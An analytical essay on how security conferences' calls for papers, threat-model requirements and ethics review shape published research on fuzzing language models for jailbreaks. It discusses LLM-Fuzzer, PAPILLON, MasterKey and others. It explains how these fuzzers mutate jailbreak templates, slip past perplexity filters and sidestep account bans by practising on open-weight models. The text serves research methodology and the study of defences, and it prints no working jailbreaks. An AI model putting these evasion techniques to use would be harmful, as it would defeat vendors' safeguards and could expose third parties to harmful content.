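# How the rules of security conferences shape research on language-model jailbreaks

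## Jailbreak fuzzing and the conferences that publish it

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content that its developers trained it to withhold. Language models learn from text that includes material on weapons, fraud and other subjects that vendors, the companies that make or serve the models, don't want them to explain. Vendors therefore train the models further to decline such requests, and some also run separate filters over what users send and what the model returns. *MASTERKEY* (Deng, Liu et al., 2024) defines a jailbreak as getting a model to output something the vendor's policy forbids. Policies differ between services, so an answer that counts as a jailbreak on one chatbot may be ordinary output on another.

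Vendors have several reasons to care about jailbreaks. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a model can produce misinformation or abusive text in quantities that no individual could write. An earlier preprint by the same team, *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), raises the commercial risk that a company may have to suspend a chatbot that users have steered into offensive content.

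In 2023, a typical jailbreak was a reusable template that set up a scenario, with a harmful question inserted into it. People wrote the templates by hand and shared them online, where vendors could also read them. *FuzzLLM* (2023) describes the result as an arms race. OpenAI patched published prompts almost immediately, and most of those on one popular collection site no longer worked on the July 2023 version of ChatGPT. But the patches were narrow. Yu and colleagues took a template that a ChatGPT update had disabled, added some text to the front, and found that it worked again. If small variations are enough to revive a blocked prompt, a program that generates variations will find jailbreaks faster than a person writing them by hand. Software testers had used such programs, called fuzzers, for decades.

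### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing is a way of testing software by feeding it large numbers of odd inputs and recording which ones make it fail. Miller and co-authors introduced it in 1990. To fuzz a program that opens image files, a tester gathers a few valid images, called seeds. The fuzzer picks one, alters some of its bytes, opens the altered file in the program and records what happens. A crash points to a bug. If the file causes no crash but reaches a part of the code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed and repeats the process. Testers call the share of code reached "coverage", and the fuzzer uses it to measure progress.

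LLM-Fuzzer keeps this loop but replaces most of its parts. The paper first appeared online in September 2023 under the name GPTFuzzer, and USENIX Security published it in August 2024.

| Step | Fuzzing a program | LLM-Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting inputs | A few valid files | 77 jailbreak templates written by people |
| Selection | Favors files that reach new code | Favors templates that have worked, with some deliberate spread |
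| Alteration | Random changes to bytes | A second language model rewrites the template |
| Execution | Run the program on the file | Send the template and a harmful question to the model |
| Evaluation | Crash, or new code reached | A judge decides whether the response is harmful |

The search returns successful templates to the pool, discards the rest, and stops when it reaches its query limit.

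Random changes to bytes turn English into gibberish, so Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the templates. They also changed how the fuzzer selects templates, because a fuzzer that always returns to its best ones soon fills the pool with descendants of a few ancestors. They adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a standard search method, so that it sometimes stops at an older template and reduces the reward for very long lines of descent.

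The loop needs only black-box access, meaning that the tester can send inputs to a model and read its outputs but can't see its internals. Software testers distinguish this from white-box fuzzing, where the tester analyzes the source code, and grey-box fuzzing, where the tester has partial knowledge. Black-box access is usually all an outsider can get to a commercial language model, and every paying customer has it. A black-box jailbreak fuzzer therefore tests products as the public uses them, but it could equally serve someone who wants the harmful answers.

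Later work has adapted this method. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024) applies it to image generators, and *PAPILLON* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from an empty pool instead of a collection of known templates. FuzzLLM, by contrast, doesn't use successful prompts to seed another round. It combines hand-made templates, features of known jailbreaks and forbidden questions into thousands of prompts and tests a sample of them. Software testers would still call this fuzzing, of the kind that generates inputs from a pattern, but it lacks the feedback that makes LLM-Fuzzer a search.

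### Judges and success rates

The biggest change, shown in the last row of the table, is how success is decided. A crash is hard to dispute, but a language model only gives an answer, and a judge has to decide whether that answer counts as a successful jailbreak. The judge can be a person, a classifier or another language model.

Yu and colleagues considered human judges too slow for the number of responses their method produces, and keyword matching, which looks for stock phrases of refusal, too inaccurate. GPT-4 was workable but expensive, and OpenAI limited the number of queries. So they trained a classifier by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a small model suited to sorting text. For the training and validation data, four of the researchers labeled 7,700 ChatGPT responses by hand in about three days, settling doubtful cases by vote. The classifier's labels matched the human ones on 96% of the responses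 held back for validation.

That is a good score, but an average can hide some of a judge's errors. *FuzzLLM* used an open-weight chat model as judge. When the researchers cut responses off after 64 tokens (word fragments), the success rate against one model rose from about 75% to 82%. That model tended to repeat the harmful question before answering it, and the judge marked short extracts containing the question as violations. In *MetaBreak*, Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) checked a more recent automated judge by hand. Of 25 responses that it had scored as successes for GPTFuzzer, 5 were not, and neither were 10 of 25 for a competing method based on persuasive rephrasing.

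In fuzzing, the judge's errors also misdirect the search, because the judge's verdicts guide it. A template that the judge wrongly marks as a successful jailbreak goes back into the pool, and templates derived from it may cause the same error.

The attack success rate, which most jailbreak papers report in their abstracts, is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the judge decides that a jailbreak worked. The choice between attempts and requests matters a great deal. Yu and colleagues report one rate for a single template, the share of questions it works on, and another for a small set of templates, the share of questions that at least one of them works on. If five templates each work on a different 20 out of 100 questions, each template has a success rate of 20%, but the set has a rate of 100%.

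Published figures are hard to compare for this reason. *FuzzLLM* gives every prompt one try and reports an overall success rate of about 13% against GPT-4. *JBFuzz* (2025) reports an average of 99% across nine models, with about a minute of fuzzing per question. *TurboFuzzLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports at least 95% on public datasets for leading models of the time, including GPT-4o. Better attacks may explain some of the gap between 13% and 99%, but some of it comes from how attempts are counted, since a fuzzer that can retry until something works will look stronger than one whose every miss counts. Monteuuis and two co-authors (2026) also found, in *The Great Pretender*, that success rates can fall by up to 30 percentage points if a prompt has to work more than once.

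### Two groups of venues

Computer scientists publish their main results at conferences more than in journals, and jailbreak papers go to two groups of them. The security conferences are USENIX Security, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The ML and NLP venues are the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and the language-processing conferences ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. The bibliography of *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) lists jailbreak papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL alongside one from USENIX Security. ("SoK" stands for systematization of knowledge, the security field's name for an analytical survey.)

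Security researchers have accepted jailbreaks as part of their field. USENIX's 2024 program had a session of four papers on jailbreaks and the malicious use of language models, including LLM-Fuzzer. The 265 papers that the NDSS Symposium accepted for 2026 also include work on jailbreaks.

A conference can shape research at four points. The first is the call for papers, which sets out the scope and requirements and which authors can read before they finish the work. In its call for 2027, USENIX describes its event as "a systems security venue" and wants machine-learning papers to be relevant to the wider systems security community. An author with an attack on a model therefore has a reason to explain which deployed system is at risk and from whom.

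Conference chairs can desk-reject a submission, which means refusing it before anyone reviews it. USENIX reserves the right to do this for poor fit, low quality or failure to follow the call for papers. It directs people submitting machine-learning papers to a separate page of instructions to help them avoid desk rejection.

The remaining submissions go to reviewers, who are other researchers in the field. They can reject a paper early or ask its authors questions during a rebuttal period. If the IEEE symposium rejects a paper, its authors must wait a year before submitting it there again.

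Finally, USENIX and IEEE differ in how they accept papers. USENIX can accept a paper subject to changes, which a reviewer called a shepherd must approve. It also makes acceptance depend on the release of any code and data that can safely be public. IEEE rules out conditional acceptance in its 2026 call for papers. Its reviewers decide based on the version they have, so authors face pressure earlier. IEEE also prints a short meta-review in every accepted paper, giving the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns.

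These meta-reviews are unusually direct evidence of what a committee rewards. The committee gave four reasons for accepting *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a jailbreak paper, for the 2027 symposium: an attack surface that earlier work had overlooked, an evaluation on two benchmarks and six commercial models with human checks, success against deployed models, and black-box access. It praised *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) for a structured framework for assessing attacks and defenses. Both reviews credit breadth of testing. Neither lists disclosure to vendors as a reason for acceptance, which is consistent with IEEE's call for papers, where disclosure is a duty and failing to meet it can get a paper rejected.

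Security conferences and ML and NLP venues all have calls for papers, chairs and reviewers, so any difference between the two groups must lie in what they ask for and how strictly they enforce it. Because the requirements change from year to year, a paper should be judged by the call it was submitted under, not a later one.

### The case papers

Five papers from security conferences can serve as cases:

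- MasterKey (NDSS, February 2024). Deng and colleagues used the timing of chatbots' responses to work out how their undisclosed defenses operated, and automated the writing of jailbreaks.
- LLM-Fuzzer (USENIX Security, August 2024), described above.
- "Do Anything Now" (CCS, 2024), by Shen, Chen and colleagues, a study of jailbreak prompts that people were already sharing. Zhu and colleagues cite it, along with MasterKey, among the earlier work on jailbreaks.
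- PAPILLON (USENIX Security, August 2025), a black-box fuzzer. Gong and colleagues gave it a two-level judge to weed out false successes.
- MetaBreak (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, May 2026). Zhu and colleagues, at the University of Georgia, exploit the hidden markers that structure a conversation, and use GPTFuzzer as one of the methods to beat.

Three fuzzing papers come from elsewhere:

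- FuzzLLM (preprint September 2023, ICASSP April 2024). ICASSP is a signal-processing conference and belongs to neither group. *Causal Front-Door Adjustment for Robust Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a later attack paper, cites the version in its proceedings.
- TurboFuzzLLM (NAACL 2025). Goel and colleagues published it in the industry track, which is for applied work.
- JBFuzz (March 2025), a preprint.

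Only two of the five security papers are about fuzzing, and only one of the three outside papers appeared at an ML or NLP venue, so differences between the groups could easily come from the subject or the authors. The cases are better evidence of what particular researchers did under particular rules than of how the groups differ on average. LLM-Fuzzer exists both as a preprint and as a reviewed paper, so readers can see what changed between the two versions, though not who asked for the changes.

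Chinese universities and companies have a visible part in this work. One author of LLM-Fuzzer was at Ant Group, the Chinese financial-technology company, and the lead author, a student at Northwestern University in the United States, did some of the research as an Ant Group intern. PAPILLON has authors at Wuhan University, Zhejiang University and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology worked on MasterKey. One of the jailbreak papers that the NDSS Symposium accepted for 2026 was written mostly at Zhejiang University and Alibaba Group. Some of the same institutions also do conventional fuzzing. USENIX's list of accepted papers for 2026 includes one on testing the software inside connected devices, with an author affiliated with both Ant Group and Tsinghua University. These papers are too few to establish what share of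 the field these institutions account for.

The affiliations also matter because they show people at one company finding weaknesses in another company's product. Ant Group's researcher helped to attack models made by OpenAI and Meta. TurboFuzzLLM came out of Amazon, and its targets included OpenAI's models. The security field has long had a custom for such cases, called coordinated disclosure, in which researchers privately tell whoever can fix the flaw and publish afterwards. Security conferences expect authors to follow this custom, just as they expect a stated attacker and a convincing evaluation. Judging whether those expectations have done any good means asking whether the attacks that security conferences publish are better tested than others, and whether their authors disclosed them more responsibly.

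## What a threat-model section must say

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, know and can do, and which system they target. Without one, a reader can't tell what a success rate means. Suppose a researcher uses a model's internal parameters to compute a jailbreak that works 90% of the time. If the developer publishes those parameters, anyone with a suitable computer could do the same. But if the developer keeps them secret, no outsider can run the attack on that model directly, and the 90% figure is a poor guide to how vulnerable the product is to outsiders.

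The threat model also determines which defenses have been tested fairly. GCG, a white-box attack from 2023, adds a computed string of characters, usually nonsense, to a harmful question. A vendor can catch it with a perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a text looks to a language model and blocks anything above a threshold. PAPILLON, by Gong and colleagues, instead uses a language model to write fluent prompts. Its prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average perplexity of about 35, below the average filter threshold of about 59. A vendor that tested its filter only on GCG would badly overrate the filter, because real attackers can write plausible sentences.

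The 2025 *SoK* on prompt security has a longer list of things to specify. It describes attackers by their goal, knowledge of the model, capabilities, need to avoid detection, and budget in tokens, computing, time or money. Capabilities include the number of queries and the use of other language models, such as the one that rewrites a fuzzer's prompts. The *SoK* also distinguishes between attacks that take one message, attacks that take a conversation, and attacks that plant text in a document the model will read later. It describes the defender in a similar way, including how much delay a defense may add.

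### What the conferences ask for

In its guidance for 2027, USENIX tells authors of machine-learning papers that they should provide a threat model with four elements:

- the envisioned attackers
- the threat surfaces, meaning the parts of the system that an attacker can reach, which may include more than the model
- the generality of the attack
- the practicality of the attack

The same list was in USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), for the previous edition. USENIX leaves the last two terms undefined.

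The guidance names jailbreaks among the relevant attacks, but a jailbreak paper must still pass USENIX's test of relevance to systems security or face desk rejection. Papers on robustness need an adversary who deliberately tries to affect the system. A study of how spelling mistakes change a model's refusals would probably fail that test, while a study of people who misspell words on purpose to get around refusals could pass. Similarly, under USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), any submission without a clear application to the security or privacy of computing systems may not get a full review.

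USENIX sorts papers by the problem they address. It puts a study that uses machine learning to find software bugs under software security, and a benchmark of attacks on language models under the security of machine learning. By that logic, a paper on a jailbreak fuzzer belongs with the benchmark, even though USENIX lists fuzzing as a topic under software security. Its authors should therefore supply the four elements.

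ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 has the same four elements and is stricter about them. Everyone submitting to its machine-learning security track must provide a threat model or explain why the paper doesn't need one. CCS asks for threat models that could occur in practice and evaluations that follow from them. It also explains how a paper might show generality, for example by demonstrating that an attack works across model families and not only on one model.

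CCS excludes collections of examples and "trial-and-error probes". Fuzzing is trial and error by design, so a paper on a jailbreak fuzzer has to show the method behind it. Yu and colleagues did this for LLM-Fuzzer by swapping its selection method for four alternatives, and by switching off its rewriting operations one at a time to see how much each contributed. A paper that only reported a few hundred prompts that happened to work would have more trouble. The examples of attacks in the CCS call include prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, but not jailbreaks. This omission probably matters little, since the list is only illustrative and CCS published "Do Anything Now" in 2024.

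The NDSS Symposium's 2027 call for papers doesn't ask for a threat model, though reviewers may still expect one. The call focuses on whether papers fit the symposium's scope. A sub-committee screens doubtful submissions, and papers that contribute mainly to AI or machine learning risk desk rejection. The call lists the security of systems based on language models as a topic, so a jailbreak paper does well to describe a system that contains a model, not just the model. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy states its 2027 scope more broadly, requiring a clear application to security or privacy. By contrast, the 2027 call for ACM ASIACCS, a smaller security conference, discourages submissions that focus primarily on machine learning.

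Scope rules like these can tempt authors to add an attacker to a study of model behavior. A good threat model should therefore affect the experiments, as CCS asks.

### What the case papers state

PAPILLON and LLM-Fuzzer are both fuzzers that appeared at USENIX Security, but only PAPILLON has a threat-model section. Readers of LLM-Fuzzer have to assemble its assumptions from different parts of the paper.

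| | PAPILLON | LLM-Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An adversary who can query the model and collect public prompts | None named; the tool is for red teams |
| Access | Black-box, with no knowledge of training or defenses | Black-box, mentioned in the discussion of earlier work |
| Query budget | Limited, but the threat model has no figure | 500 per question in the first experiment |
| Goal | Answers that are harmful, correct and relevant to the question | Responses that the judge labels harmful |

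The difference in goals shaped the evaluation, as CCS wants a threat model to do. Gong and colleagues wanted answers that an attacker could use, so a harmful response to some other question didn't count as a success. Their first judge, a small classifier, checks only for illegal content. Responses that it flags go to a second judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which also checks whether they answer the question.

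PAPILLON's threat model is less complete in other respects. The attack needs a helper model to write its prompts, but the threat model doesn't list one among the adversary's capabilities. Gong and colleagues observe elsewhere in the paper that long prompts may trigger alerts at the vendor, but the threat model doesn't cover how the vendor might respond, such as by closing the account. They also assume that the adversary has no details of the target's defenses. This limits the adversary less than it seems to, because they designed the prompts to get past perplexity filters and tested them against four published defenses. An attacker doesn't need to know which defense a vendor uses if the common ones are public.

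Yu and colleagues present LLM-Fuzzer as a way to help red teams, the specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses. This leaves it unclear whose abilities the experiments are meant to represent. A vendor's own red team can see inside the model and has no reason to fear losing its account, so it doesn't need to restrict itself to black-box access. An outside attacker does face that restriction, but also has to consider cost and the risk of detection. Yu and colleagues could fairly answer that a black-box tool works on any model without modification, which is useful to testers too. A sentence or two about the intended user would have made this clear.

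LLM-Fuzzer does provide much of what USENIX now asks for under generality and practicality. It tests its best templates on a dozen models not used in the search, and it counts both queries and tokens. A successful template for GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about $0.05 per question. So the lack of a threat-model section is partly a matter of presentation. It also isn't evidence that the paper broke a rule, since LLM-Fuzzer appeared in 2024 and the four elements come from the calls for 2026 and 2027.

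MasterKey instead targets chatbot services, including whatever defenses the companies have added around the model. Deng and colleagues tried to infer those defenses from response times, so their attacker starts without knowing the defenses and learns about them along the way. Gong and colleagues class MasterKey as a black-box attack that builds on existing prompts. They credit it with considering the filters that chatbot services use, but note that it didn't measure success against specific published defenses, whereas PAPILLON does nearly the reverse.

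This difference makes comparisons awkward. When Yu and colleagues compared LLM-Fuzzer with MasterKey, they applied MasterKey's procedure for rewriting templates to five popular jailbreaks. That is a reasonable way to compare the rewriting, but it leaves out the reconnaissance that made MasterKey an attack on services.

For "Do Anything Now", Shen and colleagues started from jailbreak prompts that people were already sharing. This shows that people would bother with such attacks, a part of practicality that a fuzzing paper can only assume. It doesn't show what those people did with the models' answers.

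### The same attack under three labels

Authors should list exactly what the attacker receives from the model. Writing "black-box" in an abstract isn't enough, because specialists can label the same attack in different ways. AutoDAN, an automated attack published at ICLR in 2024, evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. Yu and colleagues describe it as needing white-box access. Gong and colleagues write that it should count as grey-box because it needs the model's logits, the raw scores behind each choice of word, but they mark it as black-box in their own table comparing attacks. The table is wrong under the definitions in *SoK*, where partial signals such as log probabilities make an attack grey-box.

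Query budgets vary just as much. TurboFuzzLLM, the NAACL paper, allowed 4,000 queries for 200 harmful requests, an average of 20 per request. LLM-Fuzzer allowed up to 500 per question, 25 times as many. TurboFuzzLLM also tested GPTFuzzer, as LLM-Fuzzer was first called, with the smaller budget, and it succeeded on only 28% of the requests against GPT-4o. This is a fair comparison of the two fuzzers under a tight limit, but it doesn't show what GPTFuzzer could do with the budget its designers intended.

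Goel and colleagues introduce their work as red teaming, as does LLM-Fuzzer, so this framing appears in both groups of venues. Concern about inconsistent assumptions does too. In *JailbreakRadar*, an evaluation published at ACL, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) complained that researchers had studied jailbreaks in isolation, either under settings that didn't match or against only a few other methods. The same people publish in both groups and take their standards with them; three of the *JailbreakRadar* authors had also worked on "Do Anything Now".

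The 2025 *SoK* makes the most sweeping criticism. It found that papers differ so much in their threat definitions, cost assumptions and measures of success that fair comparison is often difficult or impossible. It credited only one of the seven earlier surveys it reviewed with organizing attacks by threat model. That count is somewhat harsh, because another survey did divide attacks into black-box and white-box. The *SoK* also argues for its own remedy, a set of machine-readable profiles that record query limits and other assumptions that authors often leave implicit. But the disagreement about AutoDAN and the 25-fold gap in budgets suggest that the complaint is justified.

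### A worked example

Suppose a team plans an ordinary black-box fuzzing study of commercial language models. Its threat model could look like this:

| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A customer with one paid account, a collection of public jailbreaks and a second language model to rewrite them. The customer wants usable answers to questions that the vendor's policy forbids, and knows nothing about the model's internals or filters. |
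| Threat surface | The model as the vendor serves it through its programming interface, including any filters that run there. |
| Generality | One hundred questions and models from three vendors. The team also tries successful prompts on models that it didn't use in the search. |
| Practicality | At most 500 queries per question. The team reports the cost, the time and the number of accounts it used. |

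Every line of this table affects what the team can conclude. The programming interface is convenient because a script can send thousands of requests to a fixed version of a model. The vendor's own chat website may add hidden instructions and extra filters, and the vendor may update it during the study. A high success rate through the programming interface is therefore a warning to companies that build products on it, but it doesn't show, without a separate test, that the public could get the same answers from the website. USENIX also asks researchers who test live services to consider the cost to the provider and to scale experiments down where they can, so the most realistic test isn't always appropriate.

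A query limit can make an otherwise successful attack fail. With up to 500 queries allowed per question, Yu and colleagues needed an average of about 225 against GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 345 against Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. A limit of 50 would probably have stopped many of those searches before they succeeded. A small budget can also stop an attack, and the cost depends on the target. Gong and colleagues estimated that reaching a 30% success rate on ten questions with GPTFuzzer cost about $22.55 against GPT-4, far more per question than Yu and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Either sum is small for a criminal business, though perhaps not for a teenager, so the attacker's identity belongs in the threat model.

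A study that ignores account bans will overstate the danger from an attacker with one account. If the vendor closed an account after 50 suspicious requests, an attacker who needed 225 would go through five accounts for a single question. But the attacker might avoid bans by practicing on other models first. Yu and colleagues used 150,000 queries to develop templates on three models, then tried the best five on others. At least one of the five worked on more than 80% of new questions for several of those models. If the practice models are open-weight ones running on the attacker's own computer, the vendor of the final target sees only a handful of requests. Bans and query limits look much weaker as defenses under a threat model that allows this.

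The team must also decide whether the threat surface is the model alone or the whole service, because an output filter can block a harmful answer after the model has written it. In that case the attack succeeded against the model, whose safety training failed, but not against the service, because the attacker received nothing. The vendor can learn from the first result that it depends on the filter, and the second is a better measure of what the public can get. It is misleading to measure the bare model and then write about the risk from the product.

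### Who or what is protected

A conventional threat model also names an asset, such as the data, money or machine that the attacker wants to reach. The asset in a jailbreak is hard to identify. The attacker is a legitimate user who types a request into a product and receives the output, and in the simplest case no one breaks into an account or steals a file. If the output harms anyone, it is someone outside the conversation, such as the recipient of a fraudulent email.

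This is a reason to regard jailbreaks as a content-policy problem rather than a security flaw. MasterKey's definition of a jailbreak, an output that the vendor's policy forbids, also supports this view, because a vendor could eliminate a jailbreak by relaxing the policy without changing the model. Relaxing a policy would not fix a program that leaks passwords. The harm is also uncertain, because the forbidden answer may be available in a library or through a search engine. On this view, a fuzzer shows only that an imperfect rule has exceptions, and people who study online moderation are better placed than security researchers to judge what a chatbot should refuse to write.

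One reply is that security has always involved enforcing rules that somebody chose. File permissions are a policy too, and the owner could eliminate unauthorized reading by making the file public. The problem is one of security because an adversary is deliberately trying to defeat the mechanism that enforces the rule. USENIX applies the same test to papers on robustness. The adversary can also be a legitimate user. Copy protection and anti-cheating software in games, for example, are meant to restrain people using a product they paid for.

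These conferences also cover harmful content. USENIX lists harassment, abuse and disinformation among its topics for 2027, and the NDSS Symposium includes fake news under web security. In 2024 USENIX put LLM-Fuzzer in the same session as *Malla*, a study of malicious services built on language models. As vendors connect models to other software, a jailbreak may lead to actions and not only text. The 2025 *SoK* counts abuse of a model's tools as one possible goal of an attack, and such an attack may well involve a conventional asset, such as a database the model can change.

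The reply is convincing on whether jailbreaks belong at a security conference, but it doesn't settle how serious any particular jailbreak is, and the papers provide less evidence on that. Gong and colleagues introduce their subject with a 2023 arrest over fake news made with ChatGPT and a Microsoft study of attackers who use language models for phishing and malware. Both are examples of misuse, but the paper doesn't establish that either depended on a jailbreak. If the models would have helped without one, better resistance to jailbreaks wouldn't have prevented the harm.

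It would help to treat the vendor's control over what its service produces and the safety of third parties as separate assets. A fuzzing study can show directly that the vendor's control fails. To show a threat to third parties, researchers would need evidence that the answers are accurate, that they add something to what the attacker could already find, and that people use them. PAPILLON's requirement that answers be correct and relevant is a step toward such evidence. A success rate on 100 forbidden questions is mostly evidence about the vendor's control.

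Authors can cover all four elements in the USENIX and CCS lists (attacker, surface, generality and practicality) without saying who might be hurt. For its 2026 edition, USENIX required a separate ethics appendix that considered everyone the research might affect, including society at large. For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages the appendix but no longer requires it.

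## Ethics statements and ethics review

The arguments that led to that appendix began around 2009, over research on botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Researchers could learn a lot by infiltrating one, but that meant dealing with machines whose owners had no idea that anyone was studying them. Medicine had developed rules on consent and harm in the 1970s, after abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. The Menlo Report of 2012, a US guidance document, adapted those rules to computing. It has four principles:

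- Respect for persons, which includes informed consent and protecting vulnerable people
- Beneficence, which includes weighing harms against benefits and keeping data confidential
- Justice, which includes sharing burdens fairly
- Respect for law and public interest

The Menlo Report took a long time to appear in the conferences' calls for papers. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues analyzed 99 calls from the four security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers for *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026). USENIX first mentioned ethics in its call for 2013, in one sentence. NDSS followed in 2015, and IEEE and CCS in 2017. IEEE's call for 2022 was the first to name the Menlo Report, which interviewees didn't find very "actionable". The US Department of Homeland Security has since archived the report without a replacement, though IEEE and NDSS still recommend it to authors.

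A scandal sped up the move toward ethics review. The IEEE symposium accepted a paper for 2021 that became known as "hypocrite commits". Researchers at the University of Minnesota had submitted deliberately flawed code to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used open-source operating system, to see whether they could get vulnerabilities past its developers. They hadn't asked the developers for consent. The developers objected, and the researchers withdrew the paper.

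The researchers had consulted their university's ethics board, the body that approves studies on people (in the United States, an institutional review board), but only late, on advice they received during peer review. The board decided that the work wasn't human-subjects research, as Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) recount in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*. The people affected by the work nonetheless felt that someone had experimented on them.

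IEEE and USENIX set up research ethics committees in 2022, and NDSS now has one too. Nine interviewees mentioned the Linux paper as a cause of this change, though one called it only "a catalyst". Growth also played a part, because submissions have more than doubled since 2020 and program committees no longer discuss every one in the same room, where somebody could raise an ethical worry.

Conference ethics review, unlike a university board's, happens after the researchers have finished their experiments. When reviewers flag a paper, one or two members of the conference's ethics committee read it and question the authors. The committee then makes a recommendation to the chairs, who decide. At CCS, the chairs of the subject tracks do this work instead. Under either system, a paper that no reviewer flags may never get an ethics check.

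### Four years of USENIX rules

USENIX has gone furthest in asking authors to write about ethics, and has also changed its mind most.

| Edition | What authors had to write | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A discussion of ethics, recommended where relevant | Rejection of unethical research |
| 2025 | An ethics section in every paper, with extra space for it | Rejection, whatever the paper's scientific value |
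| 2026 | A separate appendix of up to one page, normally with a stakeholder analysis | Desk rejection for a missing or inadequate appendix, or one with the wrong title |
| 2027 | Nothing compulsory, though USENIX "strongly" encourages an appendix | Questions from reviewers, and possible rejection on ethical grounds |

For 2025, USENIX also made authors attest that they had read its guidance, had considered the ethics of the work and believed they had acted ethically. Authors did not have to follow the guidelines precisely, but they did have to include an ethics section. According to Hantke and colleagues, this rule caught many authors off guard, and the conference turned away more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because they lacked the section.

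USENIX has said little to explain the change for 2027. It expects most papers to use established approaches and need limited ethical analysis, and it wants authors and reviewers to save their effort for work with new or substantial risks of harm. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every submission.

A jailbreak fuzzer is hard to classify under this policy. The method has been in print since 2023, which makes it an established approach. But each new fuzzer is designed to get harmful text out of products that the public uses, and a better one may create a substantial risk. Authors now make the first judgment themselves. A cautious team would write the appendix anyway, because reviewers can still ask for a discussion of ethics or reject the paper if it lacks a good one.

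### The current rules at other venues

| Conference | Written statement | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| CCS 2026 | Appendix required for papers with potential ethical concerns | Reviewers and track chairs |
| NDSS 2027 | Optional section | Reviewers, who can refer papers to an Ethics Review Board |
| IEEE 2027 | Form required from everyone; section added to accepted papers | Reviewers, who can refer papers to a research ethics committee |

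ACM CCS requires an appendix for papers that analyze real-world vulnerabilities, among other subjects, and tells authors to include one if they are in doubt. A fuzzing study of commercial models would almost certainly need one. CCS follows USENIX's 2026 policy for detailed guidance, and USENIX refers its own 2027 authors to the same policy, so the stakeholder analysis that USENIX made compulsory for 2026 is still part of the guidance at both conferences.

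Since USENIX changed its rules, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has had the broadest requirement of the four conferences. Every author fills in an ethics field when registering a paper. "None" is an acceptable entry, but the organizers encourage authors to explain how they reached that conclusion. Researchers who present new attacks should also discuss in detail whether anyone could use them to do harm. The NDSS Symposium lets authors who see no ethical issue leave the section out, but warns that an exemption from a university ethics board may not be enough.

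The ML and NLP venues rely more on checklists and short statements. As of 2025, NeurIPS authors had to complete a checklist with questions on ethics, social impact and safeguards for risky releases, and reviewers could refer a paper for ethics review. ACL authors filled in the Responsible NLP checklist, which included a question about whether they had discussed the risks of their work. ICML required an impact statement but supplied stock wording for authors with nothing particular to report. ICLR had a code of ethics and an optional statement.

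Security and ML conferences both ask about ethics, and some ML venues ask every author. They differ more in what their guidance covers. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) quotes the part of NeurIPS's 2023 code on ethics boards, which tells researchers who interact with human participants to follow their institution's procedures, or an informal equivalent if there are none. A team that sends prompts to a chatbot has no human participants and could skip that clause. The security conferences have guidance for such a team, on testing live services and on tools that others may misuse, because their authors have been breaking into systems for decades.

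Cranor and colleagues also recommend that an ethics committee be smaller and more multidisciplinary than a program committee. IEEE draws its ethics committee from the program committee, so the ethics committee's members are mostly security researchers. They will understand an attack better than a university board would, but they may be less able to advise on the people it could hurt.

### Two surveys of published papers

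Sri Ramulu and colleagues provide a baseline from 2024, just before the rules tightened, when none of the four security conferences required an ethics discussion. They examined all 1,154 papers the conferences published that year. Three researchers coded the papers by hand, consulting closely on the first 460 and then working individually. The lead author spot-checked a tenth of the total.

| Papers from 2024 | Number | Share |
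|---|---|---|
| No discussion of ethics | 839 | 73% |
| Some discussion of ethics | 315 | 27% |
| With a dedicated section | 270 | 23% |
| Naming the Menlo Report | 36 | 3% |

Many of the 839 papers that didn't discuss ethics were proofs, system designs or methods for finding flaws, without human subjects or specific vulnerabilities to report. Of the 116 papers with human subjects, 102 discussed ethics. Only about one in five of the rest did (213 of 1,038), which is the better baseline for jailbreak papers, since most of those don't study people. Counting the 36 mentions of the Menlo Report understates its influence, because 251 papers covered at least one of its principles. But only 159 papers, or 14% of the total, discussed the balance of risks and benefits, which matters most for a new attack.

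The share depends partly on how papers are counted. Hantke and colleagues searched the same four conferences' papers for ethics-related terms and got 22% for 2024, five percentage points lower than the hand count. Their figures ranged from 16.5% at CCS, which gave authors the least guidance that year, to 28.3% at USENIX. Guidance may prompt authors to discuss ethics, but the conferences also publish different mixes of subjects, which could affect the figures.

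*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller survey of language-processing research. It covers 80 peer-reviewed papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, found by searching for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion". Sixty were from 2019 to 2023 and twenty from 2024. The researchers first looked for an ethics section, then read the parts where authors usually reflect on their work, and finally searched the whole text for words containing "ethic". They found no discussion of ethics in 41 papers (51%).

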